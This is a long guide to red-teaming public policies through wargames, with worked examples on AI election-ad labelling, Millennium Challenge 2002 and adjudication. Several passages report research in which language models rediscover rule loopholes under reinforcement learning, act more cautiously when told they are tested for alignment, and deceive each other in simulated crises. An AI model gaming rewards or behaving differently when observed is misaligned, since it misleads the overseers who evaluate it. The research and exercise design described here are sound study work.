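**Red's countermoves.** Red, playing a rival campaign, releases an unlabelled advertisement a week before the vote. The commission finishes its investigation after the election, and the campaign pays the fine from its remaining funds. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified 164 AI-made US political advertisements by 4 September, with spending of just under $80 million. That averages nearly $490,000 per advertisement, so a $5,000 fine would add about 1% to the cost.

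Real enforcement can be slow as well. In July, Oregon's public broadcaster reported that an investigation into a congressional candidate's AI videos was still going on after the candidate had lost the primary (OPB, 2026). *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a video run by a candidate for governor of New York, with AI-generated versions of the sitting governor, who is the candidate's opponent, and the mayor of New York City. The video never mentioned AI, although a state law requires it to. The opposing party filed a complaint in August.

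Red's other countermove exploits the definition. Red makes an advertisement in which an AI-generated opposition leader reads, in a sneering voice, posts that the real leader wrote years ago. Red argues that the leader did say these things, so the advertisement needs no label. PolitiFact reports that the National Republican Senatorial Committee published a similar advertisement in Texas, in which an AI-generated version of James Talarico, a Senate candidate, read his real posts.

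**Blue revises the rule.** It now covers any realistic AI-generated image or voice of a real person, whether or not the words are genuine. Broadcasters and platforms must get a declaration from the sponsor before they run a political advertisement, and the commission can order an unlabelled one off the air within 24 hours. Blue also requires a label in the file's metadata (information stored with a video but not shown to viewers), so platforms can check for it automatically. Colorado and Washington require such a label, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*.

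Blue says it should have planned its first move by working backwards from election day. Instead, it copied the 30-day limit from the commission's ordinary complaints procedure without asking how late a decision could come and still matter.

A drawback of the wider definition is that accurate statements may now be labeled. The Kansas Press Association article cites a study in which people rated headlines as less accurate when they had an AI label. A small campaign that uses cheap AI footage to make a true accusation could lose credibility it deserves.

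Under the NATO centre's rules, the round would end with blue's revision. Under the Swedish agency's rules, red gets another turn, and it complies with the revised policy. It labels the hospital advertisement, declares it to every platform and shows it to millions of people. The policy still has a weakness, because the commission has no power to stop this.

The label might not protect those people. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read political messages with different labels or none. Of those who saw a label naming an AI or a human author, 94.6% believed it, but the researchers found no evidence that AI labels made the messages significantly less persuasive. Similarly, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labeling a news article about a proposed policy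 made readers think it less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy, but did not change their support for it.

Both experiments dealt with arguments about policy, and a fabricated video of a politician may work differently. The Kansas Press Association article describes two other experiments, with 7,579 Americans, that come closer because they used misleading AI-generated images. Warning labels made people less likely to believe the claims, but labels that simply identified the content as AI-generated barely changed their willingness to share it. Blue's label might therefore weaken belief in the hospital promise without slowing its spread, which would fall short of the success blue promised.

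Blue could ask for a ban instead. Maryland prohibits some deceptive election deepfakes even if they carry a warning, but prosecutors have to prove both intent and actual or intended harm, and the law does not define the harm. A ban would be a new intervention with its own definitions for red to attack.

**Sorting.** The players put stickers on what the commission would need to be able to do.

| Capability | Sticker | Reason |
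| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate a complaint | Yellow | Staff do this now, but too slowly near an election |
| Order an advertisement off the air within 24 hours | Red | The commission lacks the legal power and has nobody on duty at weekends |
| Recognise AI footage when the sponsor denies using it | Red | No one on the staff has the skills |
| Explain the rule to campaigns | Green | The commission already briefs every party before an election |
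| Limit the effect of a labelled fake | Red | No player proposed a way to do it |

The problem in the last row may be the day's most valuable finding, since extra staff alone would not fix it. A commission that had only counted violations could have reached full compliance without noticing it.

### What does not fit into a day

The round above took the public's reaction from published experiments because the players could only have guessed at it. Players in the Swedish trials also couldn't test the public's reaction. The blue teams proposed dialogues with worried citizens, but every player worked for the organisation, so nobody could find out whether citizens would attend or believe what they heard. A neutral player can raise a plausible objection on the public's behalf, but cannot show how many people share it.

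Players can also ignore costs too easily, because they can create something like a weekend rota in one sentence. The guide includes a question about what resources each improvement would need, and the Swedish organisations named dedicated staff, budgets and advanced tools, which is a sensible start to a budget request. Someone still has to work out how much each improvement would cost and what the organisation would give up to fund it.

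Slow changes in how people treat a rule are even harder to reproduce. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reports that 48% of the 33 AI-made advertisements the project had found by May 2026 carried a disclaimer. By September, the share had fallen to 31% of 164 advertisements. In October, Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, similarly reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

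Campaigns may have noticed that nobody was punishing their rivals. But the newer advertisements may also have come from places that require no label, or the project may have become better at finding unlabelled ones. The figures can't show which explanation is right, and neither can a one-day game, because players don't have time to get used to ignoring a rule. The game also can't show whether an organisation that promises to recruit and train specialists will still be doing so a year later.

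Evaluators face a related problem after a policy takes effect. In *Operationalising the Framework for Evaluating Capability against Information Influence Operations*, Sörensen and Pamment (2023) point out that a countermeasure's effects are often hard to measure in the short to medium term, because so much else is happening around it, and that some of its consequences may be unforeseen. To judge a public awareness campaign, they say, an evaluator would have to measure people's understanding before and after it. For the label rule, the commission would need to survey voters before the first label appeared.

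## What the red team wants, knows and may do

In the labelling example, red played a rival campaign that wanted to win an election, could easily afford the fine, knew blue's whole rule and was free to break the law. A red team set up differently would have found different weaknesses, so before play starts organisers have to settle red's goal, its resources, what it knows of blue's plan and what it may do.

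### The goal

A red team can try to destroy a policy, profit from it or just avoid it. Suppose the organisers replay the labelling game with blue's revised rule, which lets the commission order an unlabelled advertisement off the air within 24 hours, and they change only red's goal.

If red wants to destroy the rule, it tries to cause a scandal by tricking the commission into pulling a popular, genuine advertisement, then goes to court and calls the rule censorship. If red wants to profit from the rule, it needs the rule to survive. It complains about its opponent's genuine footage two days before the vote, so that the advertisement is off the air while officials check it. If red is an advertising agency that only wants to avoid trouble, it may put "AI-generated" on everything it makes, including real footage, because that costs less than checking each clip. Voters then learn to ignore the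 label. A commission that had faced only a red team trying to destroy the rule would have prepared for a court case and never thought of banning false labels.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, saw a similar effect in a game with AI players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, and did so again when the analysts gave red extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when the analysts told red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. The change of goal apparently mattered far more than the extra weapons, although League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have established the cause.

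### Opponents who are not enemies

Many people who undermine a policy have nothing against it. A firm that complies as little as possible treats the rule as a cost, and Yew and colleagues approached the EU's AI Act from this perspective. They cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who compares tax lawyers and accountants to hackers because they search the tax code for loopholes. An organiser who wants a red team to look for loopholes might do better to recruit accountants than former military officers.

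In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether pursuing gain is enough to uncover loopholes. They took 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes had later been closed, removed the repairs, and built a simulation around each that scored a language model on results such as money saved. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered 61% of them through reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely). In the airline ticket simulation, one plan for cheap travel exploited nine of the ten weaknesses that the repairs had addressed. Making the penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the discovery of the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found.

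These loopholes are public knowledge, so the model may have read about some of them. The same model found 54% of them without further training when the researchers sampled many plans from it. The trained model found 52% of the loopholes that the researchers had invented, and it did not consistently beat the untrained model on these. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the value of training, but fairly good evidence that a player who is rewarded for results, and never asked to cheat, will end up exploiting gaps in the rules.

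Other people do damage by mistake, like the "blunderers" on CSER's maps. A control team can introduce such mistakes at random. Payne (2026) did this in *AI Arms and Influence*, which simulated a nuclear crisis between leaders played by AI. The program occasionally replaced a leader's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. That leader knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action.

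In the labelling game, an honest campaign could receive a card stating that its editing software had stripped the label from a video. Blue would see an unlabelled advertisement a week before the vote and have to decide whether to punish the sponsor. If Blue imposed the full penalty, the players would see how the rule affects people who were trying to obey it.

### Resources, knowledge and limits

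Almost any policy fails against an opponent who can do everything at once, so red's victory means little unless its resources are limited. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, used tokens to limit resources in a July 2026 exercise. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how members of Congress defended US transport networks during a crisis over Taiwan, while a custom AI agent played China. Both sides divided their tokens among ten targets, from ports and railways to the AI systems that plan shipments. To win a move, a side needed three more tokens on a target than its opponent.

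The members spread their tokens widely. The agent concentrated on west coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, then added attacks on logistics software that the members had left exposed. This is a useful warning about thin defences, but it depends on the scoring rule. The best strategy might have been different if one extra token had been enough to win, or if ten had been necessary.

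The agent was also well informed. It could adapt to the members' defensive choices, and a second agent predicted their moves for it. Human red teams can be just as well informed. *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* (Sullivan, 2024) quotes General John Hyten on a red team that had studied the United States for 20 years and "knew exactly what we're going to do before we did it".

When testing a policy, organisers can sensibly start by letting red read whatever will be public, such as the text of the law, and withholding what officials would keep confidential, such as which complaints they check first. They can then reveal the confidential part and play again. If red wins only the second time, blue has learned that the policy depends on that information staying confidential, and can ask how long officials could keep it secret.

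Limits on the red team rule out moves that a real opponent could not or would not make. Zwarts (2025), in the RAND Europe presentation *Wargaming and red-teaming*, lists common faults that make these limits necessary: red players act out stereotypes, follow their personal preferences, choose the most logical or most aggressive option, or test the system to "see what happens".

But limits can also hide weaknesses. If red is not allowed to break the law, the commission will learn nothing about fraud. Organisers should write the limits down before play and publish them with the results, partly because they may be tempted to add more once red is winning. According to Sullivan, the leadership did this in Millennium Challenge 2002, when it reset the game and heavily constrained red.

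Time also limits the red team. In Payne's tournament, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, and the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a red team that isn't told the election date could easily play differently from one that is.

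### Who plays red

Insiders on the red team know where their organisation is weak. In the Swedish trials, teams of colleagues immediately targeted the investigations and partnerships that the blue team relied on. However, insiders may share the assumptions that produced the weakness, and they have to keep working with the blue team after the exercise. They may also know little about the people they are playing. For example, an election official has probably never had to buy an advertisement on a tight budget.

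Subject experts are better at judging which moves are realistic, but they can be too quick to dismiss a move because nobody has tried it. The Center for Advanced Red Teaming (CART) at the University at Albany therefore advises organisers to include some sessions with non-experts, who bring more varied perspectives.

Professional red players are experienced at these exercises. Sullivan took part in 12 American wargames in five years, nine of them as red commander, and observes that many blue players are trying out their plans for the first time. Red's experience helps it find weaknesses quickly, but it also makes blue's defeat harder to interpret, because blue may have had a good plan and too little practice. A professional who moves between subjects may also rely on favourite attacks and miss local details, such as nobody at the commission working on Sundays.

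Most of this is based on practitioners' experience and common sense, so depending on one type of player would be unwise. For the label rule, a reasonable red team might combine a commission official, a media lawyer and someone who has bought political advertisements.

### Changing the red players

After a single game, nobody can tell whether red made a move because the situation called for it or because one player happened to think of it. In January 2020, CART tried to separate these explanations by changing the red players and keeping the others. *Red Teaming Great Power Competition in the CENTCOM AOR* (Ackerman, Wetzel and colleagues, 2020) describes four four-hour sessions, held over two days, about the Middle East after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

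New people played the red countries (China, Iran and Russia) in every session. In the first three sessions, the same scholars played the United States (blue) and Saudi Arabia, Israel and the European Union ("green"), and the same people ran the control team. In the fourth, students played all the countries. Each game covered 2020 to 2022 in three rounds, and players wrote down their goals, assumptions and actions so that the researchers could compare them.

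In most sessions, all three red countries aimed to reduce American influence, and China and Russia set out to push US forces out of the region. Iran's behaviour depended more on who played it. Only one of its four players made acquiring a nuclear weapon an explicit strategic goal. In one session Iran gave up its nuclear weapons as part of a peace agreement, and in another it became less willing to negotiate.

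When different red players keep making the same move against the same opponents, the situation probably encourages it. A move that appears only once may depend on an unusual player or on something that happened earlier in the game. In the short-term lets example, if every red team registers flats in relatives' names, the city should close that loophole first. It should still consider an attack that only one team found, since a real landlord could think of it too.

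The comparison has some weaknesses. CART briefed the red players on each country's leaders, recent actions and attitude to the United States, so they may have made the same choices because they had read the same briefings. Zwarts warns that organisers dictate much of what happens in an exercise just by writing the briefing. The blue and green players also gained experience with each session, so they were not constant. The European Union made gains in the students' session after setbacks in the other three, but every country had a new player by then, so the result can't show what expertise contributes.

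Ackerman and colleagues describe much of their analysis as illustrative. With more money, they would run at least 12 to 15 sessions, with recognised experts in every role in at least a third of them. They would also vary one event at a time, for example having the US administration win re-election in half the games and lose in the rest. Zwarts mentions a 24-session experiment on whether any conditions would lead Russia to accept a peace agreement, so this scale is feasible. Zwarts also recommends playing out several of a single red team's approaches and comparing them, which may be easier for an organiser who can't recruit a dozen teams.

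### The wording of the instructions

The best evidence on how instructions steer a red team comes from AI red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including their length, the harms they named and whether they gave examples. They also rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave them all to the same AI attacker.

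Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. The success rate was 14.9% for medium-length instructions, 18.0% for short ones and 19.2% for long ones. Overall, attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad area of harm than when they named a narrow one, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions had the most success. The researchers deliberately varied only the type of harm and how precisely the instructions named it. The examples and definitions came with the original five texts, so some other feature of those texts may explain the apparent effects of examples and definitions.

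These percentages shouldn't be applied to a policy game, because no people took part and the targets were AI models. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm may trigger a model's safety refusals, and a law has nothing comparable. Their argument that coverage is a design decision does seem to apply to policy games, because an exercise can't certify the absence of problems that nobody told the red team to look for. If the instructions in the labelling game are "get an unlabelled advertisement past the commission", no player will think of labelling everything. Organisers should therefore publish the instructions along with the findings.

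AI players can be sensitive to wording. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war in 32 situations. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut their average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the models before the sentence was added, and civilian casualties were the most important for 12 afterwards. An organiser who tells an AI red player that it is taking part in a safety test may therefore get an unrealistically gentle opponent.

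### An AI-played Russia

The National Security Institute at George Mason University tested an AI-played adversary in November 2025. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played the blue team. They had 30 minutes per turn to agree on a response by majority.

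ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia without special training. In its prompt, the institute assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the largest for Putin's regime, and instructed the model to consider strategic priorities. The prompt also included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. Each turn, the model had to make one national decision, which could contain several actions. A gamemaster checked the decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

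The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then judged the play coherent and, in many ways, recognisably Russian. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model's response included armed coastguard vessels, a protest at the UN Security Council, a ban on Arctic crude exports and staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. Some blue players wanted to keep up the pressure, while others urged restraint because they feared losing the public argument. Exposing a split like this is one of the most useful things a red team can do for an alliance.

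The judges also found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate move, although one expert likened Russia's approach to a repeated game of chicken. Its plans ran smoothly, without the supply problems, corruption and distorted information that hamper real Russian operations. It sometimes seemed to apply pressure regardless of what NATO did, and it rarely explained why it chose one action over another. It also made factual mistakes, such as citing a maritime safety treaty as the basis for a kind of zone the treaty does not provide for.

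Several of these faults probably came from the prompt. The penalty made caution score better, and the institute had described Putin's regime as an institution with a weight but gave no guidance on Putin's temperament or appetite for risk. The factual errors may matter less in future games, since ChatGPT 4.0 was already an old model. The harder problem is that no human red team played the same scenario, so the test can't show whether people would have done better. The experts could judge only whether the moves were plausible, and Wolfe acknowledges that their accuracy is inherently difficult to validate.

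### Gentle models and fierce ones

Other tests have produced conflicting results about how AI models play. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in four crisis simulations, using the same lists of possible actions. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation and showed little adversarial reasoning, which would be a serious weakness in a red player.

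The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. The drop may be partly due to a difference in procedure. Under the published prompt, the models chose actions for both rounds at once, whereas the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again.

The models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises were much more aggressive than those in League and Dawson's games. They tried to deceive each other and never chose to give way, even under intense pressure. League and Dawson suspect that the results differed because of the players' goals, or because of whether players chose moves from a menu or wrote their own. Until someone tests this properly, an organiser can't assume that an AI red team will be too gentle or too aggressive, and should try out the actual instructions before the game.

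League and Dawson expect hundreds of runs with AI players to take hours, where human games would take months, so CART's 12 to 15 sessions would no longer be a problem. But they point out that repeating a game with one model also repeats that model's biases. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else was happening. To vary the red players properly, organisers would need different models as well as more runs.

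Human players also bring experience that is hard to put in a prompt. An article in War on the Rocks argues that wargame data are fundamentally human because players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that might never come up in an interview. For example, a landlord who has dealt with city inspectors for years would know which threats the inspectors carry out.

CSIS wants Congress to test draft bills against a capable AI red team. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar use for models that find loopholes, but insist that human experts check each loophole before anyone acts on it. For the short-term lets rule, a model could produce a hundred ways round the 90-night limit in an afternoon, and a few landlords could then say which they would try.

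## Deciding what each move achieves

Once red has announced a move, someone has to decide whether it works. This was easy in the short-term lets example because the wording of the rule gave the answer, but most rulings are harder. If red spreads rumours about ten banks at once, the control team has to decide how many of them the Bank of England's officials can check, and then how many customers believe the denials. Blue's next moves depend on these decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023), a guide to games about attitudes and behaviour, warns that flawed adjudication can lead to "false lessons and strategic miscalculation".

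### Four ways to reach a ruling

Organisers can settle some questions before play by writing fixed rules. If an official takes three hours to check a rumour, six officials can check six of ten rumours in that time, while the other four spread unanswered. The token rule in CSIS's transport game was also fixed. Such rules need data, or at least a defensible estimate, for every kind of move the organisers expect. They leave a good record, because anyone with the inputs can work out the result again. But they don't cover unexpected moves by red, and a wrong number produces the same wrong answer every time. The Ministry of Defence observes that techniques for quantifying influence typically make the results more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

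Expert judgement copes better with surprises. The control team listens to both sides and rules, which takes minutes and needs no rulebook but requires people who know the whole range of possible effects. Unless the experts have to write down their reasons, the only record is the verdict. The same experts may also judge the same move differently at another time. The worst danger is that an expert's assumption becomes a fact in the game. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes an American exercise of 2001 in which controllers told the red commander that blue had destroyed all 21 of red's deeply buried missiles, although blue's commander had never known where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them.

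A third method makes the players argue before anyone rolls a die. RAND designed a version for the US Marine Corps, which the Ministry of Defence sets out step by step:

1. Judges give the proposed action a draft score for difficulty and another for how well the team has planned it.
2. The team describes the action and its intended effect, and gives three reasons why it will work.
3. After a few minutes' preparation, the opponents give three reasons why it will fail or achieve less.
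4. The first team answers with up to three counterarguments.
5. The judges adjust their scores, add one for the strength of the debate, and combine them into a target number.
6. Someone rolls the dice. The gap between the roll and the target decides how well or badly the action goes, from "astounding success" to "critical failure".

Organisers of games about constitutional safeguards also used dice in 2024. Players' arguments are the most useful record this method produces, since they show which assumptions a move depends on. The method needs a skilled facilitator and well-informed judges. It can also reward eloquence, so a lawyer on the red team may get better odds than a landlord with the same plan.

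Players can also agree on the outcome among themselves. This is quick, and if red and blue both think a move would work, the control team has little reason to object. It requires players who know the subject and are willing to concede a point. A vote records how divided they were, but only if it is secret, because junior staff may otherwise follow their manager. Even a unanimous vote can mislead when the players all come from the same office and share a mistaken belief about the public.

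Organisers can combine these methods. In what the Ministry of Defence calls "deliberative" adjudication, a fixed rule produces a provisional result and the participants then discuss whether to accept it. In the bank run, the provisional result might be that four rumours go unanswered, and a former bank official might object that staff would deal with the largest banks first. The Ministry also suggests ruling on the same move by several methods. If the results differ, the control team at least knows that the outcome is uncertain.

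### Why beliefs are harder to judge than physical damage

Military umpires can draw on about 200 years of wargaming, operational research and history. According to the Ministry of Defence, the chance that a particular missile will destroy a given vehicle is known well enough to support sound conclusions. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that an official notice will calm a frightened customer, and there is no generally accepted model of how people respond to attempts to influence them. This matters for most policy games because policies usually work by changing what people do.

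Attempts at persuasion can also backfire. A missile that misses a tank leaves it unchanged, but a politician may respond to attempted coercion by exposing the whole operation. A die roll that allows only success or failure excludes this possibility, so the control team should decide beforehand which results would count as a backfire.

The size of an action is a poor guide to its effect. One viral post might halt a crowd of thousands. Effects can also set off further effects. In the Ministry's example, a failed attempt to coerce someone leads their supporters to protest, the protest becomes a riot, and rioters loot businesses, which causes ethnic tension because of who owns the businesses. The Ministry estimates that players need about five or six turns to explore such a chain, whereas the NATO centre's workshop gives each challenge a single round. Timing is another difficulty because a cyberattack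 can take effect in seconds, while economic pressure may take years.

The people whose beliefs matter rarely take part in the exercise, and the Ministry regards any insight from their stand-ins as speculative until real people's behaviour changes. Some organisers have tried to represent the audience more closely. In 2021, Canada's defence research agency ran games for a NATO working group in which up to 50 participants played residents of a fictional country, talked on a closed social media system and answered regular polls about their attitudes. For one game, CART, the red-teaming centre at Albany, recruited 223 people who had grown up in one of the countries concerned. Fifty people playing residents are probably a better guide than one expert's guess, though their reactions are still role-played.

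Some designers put numbers on beliefs anyway. One of the Ministry's examples is a track showing how strongly an audience supports its government. An attempt to shift opinion has an 80% chance of success in the middle of the track and 30% at either end, because committed partisans are harder to move. The principle is plausible, but a designer could just as easily have chosen 60% and 10%. Elsewhere the Ministry advises against quantifying influence effects without a validated set of formulae. For a policy game, a sensible compromise is to use published experiments where they exist, as in the labelling example, and mark every other figure as a guess.

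### What a 60% chance can show

Suppose experts give red's rumour campaign a 60% chance of starting a bank run. The control team rolls a ten-sided die, and red succeeds on a 1 to 6. The die shows 7, so there is no run. Anyone who reads only the result will think the policy held, although the experts expected it to fail more often than not.

Rolling again helps less than one might expect. If *p* is the chance of success and *n* is the number of independent replays, the standard error of the observed success rate (roughly, how far it typically falls from *p*) is:

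√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/10) ≈ 0.15

Ten replays therefore give a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Red would win five to seven times in about two-thirds of such sets, and four times or fewer in about one set in six. Reducing the standard error to five points would take 96 replays.

Comparing two drafts is harder still. If the experts think that blue's repair cuts red's chance of success from 60% to 40%, ten replays of each version estimate the difference with a standard error of about 22 points, which is larger than the 20-point improvement.

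More replays would reduce this error, but they would only recover the 60% and 40% that the judges supplied. If red's real chance were 20%, a million rolls would still give an answer close to 60%. Only a comparison with real events could test whether the judges' assumptions are right. Replaying with different judges is more informative than adding replays with the same ones, because it shows how much the result depends on who is ruling.

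The die is still useful during play because it stops the most senior person from dictating the outcome and sometimes makes blue deal with an event that everyone thought unlikely. For the analysis, though, the judges' estimates are more useful than the roll. Estimates of 55%, 60% and 65% have the same average as estimates of 30%, 60% and 90%, but in the second case the judges disagree about something important, and the organisers should find out what. If the move matters enough, the organisers can also continue the game from both outcomes.

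### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute about adjudication arose from Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million military exercise. US Joint Forces Command ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002, with more than 13,500 service members. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the exercise as a test of whether a joint force could carry out "rapid decisive operations", a new concept of fast, coordinated warfare. Congress had required the command to combine live troops with computer simulation.

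The scenario was set in 2007. An American force (blue) faced a rogue commander in a Gulf country that most participants took to be Iran or Iraq. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, played the commander and led the red team. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said beforehand that the exercise was "free play" and that red could win.

Blue sent red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, explains that red's commander concluded that war was coming whatever he did. Red had kept its plans off the radio by using couriers for sensitive messages and lights to signal aircraft. On 26 July it flew a rehearsal with about two-thirds of the planes it meant to use, and blue did not react. After more American amphibious ships came through the straits early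 on 27 July, red struck first.

The red team fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed the ships' defences. Zenko puts the losses at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, and quotes Van Riper's estimate that the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

The control team then ruled that blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the controllers worked backwards to this figure from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". Kernan had told them to refloat the fleet, and play resumed.

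Red had faced limits from the start. It could not launch significant attacks at night except in response to blue, and it could not disrupt blue's deployment before the exercise opened. After the restart, the limits became much tighter:

- On 29 July, the exercise director began giving orders directly to red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper.
- A revised rule for the night shift let blue start combat on land but not red. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, presents this as a general ban, but Van Riper's report applies it only to the night.
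- Controllers had red switch on air-defence radars so that blue could find and destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived and were in the way.
- They forbade red to shoot at the aircraft bringing in blue's troops, and refused its requests to use chemical weapons.
- On 5 August, when blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, they told red to script a surrender on two of them.

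Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser. He later called the exercise "a sham intended to prove what they wanted to prove". The command's final report, which the public did not see for about a decade, supports part of this charge. Zenko quotes a passage from it that says "the end state was scripted" and that the scripting ensured a blue victory.

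Kernan gave the other side in a briefing that September, published by the U.S. Department of Defense as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise a landing, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because the services needed them for operations. If the fleet had stayed sunk, the scenario would have had no place for the landing. If red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real force would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the troops in the exercise could not have done either.

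Kernan also argued that the simulation had made blue too easy to hit. The live ships had to keep to peacetime training lanes close to shore, and the computer moved their simulated counterparts to the same positions, although the navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because those defences were firing at civilian traffic. The first result was therefore partly an artefact of how the exercise was set up.

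Van Riper's report deals with a different fault, which had stopped some of blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. To correct for this, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience, who had assessed the damage, removed every hit from an air-launched missile. This saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The correction makes it hard to blame the defeat on that fault, but it doesn't account for the fleet's position or its disabled defences.

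The reset was reasonable, since cancelling the landing would have wasted training that could not easily be rescheduled. But afterwards the controllers made rulings to keep to a timetable, and those rulings could not show whether the new concepts worked against an enemy who was free to respond. Senior officials still told the press that the exercise had validated all 11 major concepts. But in September Kernan said that only two of the four main ones were ready to go forward, which counts against the idea that the command simply approved everything it had set out to prove.

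The exercise still taught some people a great deal. Zenko reports that blue's commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, admitted that red had "sunk my damn navy", used the lessons to fend off later attacks, and went on to set up at least 20 red teams. But the command did not test the opening attack separately. It could have rerun it in simulation alone, with the ships over the horizon and their defences on, while the live troops carried on with the landing.

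Organisers of policy games will sometimes need a reset too, such as when red wins in the first ten minutes and 16 people have set aside the day. Before changing anything, they should record the first result, the ruling, any fault they suspect in the model and the reason for starting again. The second game has different rules, so a blue win in it does not cancel blue's defeat in the first.

### What to write down

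A log should let someone who was not there understand and challenge a ruling. The invented entry below is from the labelling game, when red tries to get an opponent's genuine advertisement taken off the air.

| What to log | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Situation | Two days before the vote; the commission can remove an unlabelled AI advertisement within 24 hours |
| Move and intended effect | Red reports genuine footage as AI-made, to keep it off the air while officials check |
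| Red's reasoning, written before the ruling | Officials can't identify AI footage quickly and will play safe |
| Blue's reply | It will ask the sponsor for the original recording |
| Each judge's estimate, before discussion | 50%, 60%, 70% |
| Ruling and reasons | 60%; the recording may take a day to arrive |
| Die roll and result | 4, so red succeeds; the advertisement is off the air for one day |
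| Dissent | One judge thinks a campaign could produce the recording within an hour |
| What would settle it | Ask three campaigns how long they would need |
| Reset | None |

Players should write down their reasoning when they make each decision, because the Ministry of Defence finds that they tend to revise it once they know the outcome. The ministry also wants organisers to collect data from the judges as rigorously as from the players. Keeping these records takes time, but not every move needs a detailed ruling, so the control team can keep full records only for moves that change the course of the game.

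Dissent belongs in the main record. Van Riper's report has a table that lists the ships with the naval expert's verdict beside the control team's, which is what a later reader needs. But he wrote the report separately, classified it secret and gave six copies to senior leaders, who never responded. Jones requested it in 2013 and received a partly censored version 11 years later. In the labelling game, three phone calls would be enough to check the dissenting judge's objection, provided that the commission sees the objection before it finishes redrafting the rule.

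## Ways an intervention fails or backfires

A policy fails if it does not achieve its aim, and it backfires if it leaves matters worse than they would have been without it. A log of rulings shows what happened in a game, but the organisers still have to sort the bad results this way, because a policy that does nothing needs a different fix from one that does harm.

### Compared with what?

To identify a backfire, organisers need to know what would have happened without the policy, which nobody can observe. Suppose landlords in the city with the 90-night limit let 1,000 flats for more than 90 nights a year, and the council wants the limit to cut that number to 800. A year later it is 1,200. If a tourism boom would otherwise have pushed the number to 1,400, the limit prevented 200 of these lets but missed its target, although comparing the two years would suggest that it had backfired. It backfired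 only if the number would have stayed below 1,200 without the limit.

A policy can also achieve its aim but cause a different harm. Stratil (2024) gives the example of wells in Bangladesh, which reduced deaths from diarrhoeal disease by replacing polluted surface water. But the groundwater contained arsenic, and the wells exposed an estimated 40 million people to harmful concentrations. Whether the wells did more harm than good depends on how one weighs the lives saved against the poisoning.

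Evaluators use the term "paradoxical effect" when a programme worsens an outcome it was supposed to improve. The same programme can also have no effect on another outcome. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* cites a trial in which Achievement for All, a British school improvement programme, had no effect on attendance and a paradoxical effect on reading progress. An evaluator who measured only attendance would have concluded that the programme didn't work, but would have missed the harm to reading.

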